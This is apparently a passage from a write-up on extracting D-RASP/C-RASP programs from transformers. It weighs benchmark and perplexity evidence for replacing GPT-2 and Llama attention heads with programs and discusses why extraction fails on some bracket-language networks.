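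This conclusion is doubtful for the question-answering results, because deleting the same heads had nearly the same effect on the benchmarks as replacing them with programs. This held until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. A program that replaces a dispensable head passes this test whether or not it describes the head correctly. The perplexity results are better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested, and using programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced.

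Even a program that perfectly predicted a head's attention weights would describe only part of what the head does. The model's own matrices would still determine what information the head copies and what later layers do with it. These programs can also call software that analyzes grammar, so a program may accurately predict that a head attends from a verb to its subject without showing how the network identifies the subject.

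### What a failed extraction means

Any transformer whose layer normalization can be made linear has an exact D-RASP program, so for such a transformer, failure means only that the method found no short program. The method can also fail when the task has a short program, as it did for one of the bracket networks. It succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, because replacing the layer normalization changed that network's answers too much. The depth-3 network had perfect accuracy on long inputs, and the depth-4 program would solve its task if the 4 were changed to a 3. The network might count brackets in a form that depends on normalization, or it might solve the task another way.

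In another case, the failure to extract a program may have been a useful warning. One network had perfect accuracy on long inputs for a language in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0, although no C-RASP program exists for that language. The researchers suspect that their random test strings were too easy to reveal the network's mistakes.

Networks that fail on longer inputs could be hard to decompile only because they behave erratically on them. To check this, the researchers tested six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths, requiring a match only at those lengths. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, the match stayed near zero once the layer normalization was made linear. Keeping the original normalization didn't help much in general, since most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections.

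This makes it more likely that many of these networks have no short program, but the search may still have missed some. Testing the decompiler on networks with known algorithms and realistic weights, such as those in InterpBench, would measure how often it misses a program that exists. For language models, it would be more informative to look for a program for one narrow task. Induction heads, which researchers have already found in these models, are a good place to start because they work like the extracted copying program.
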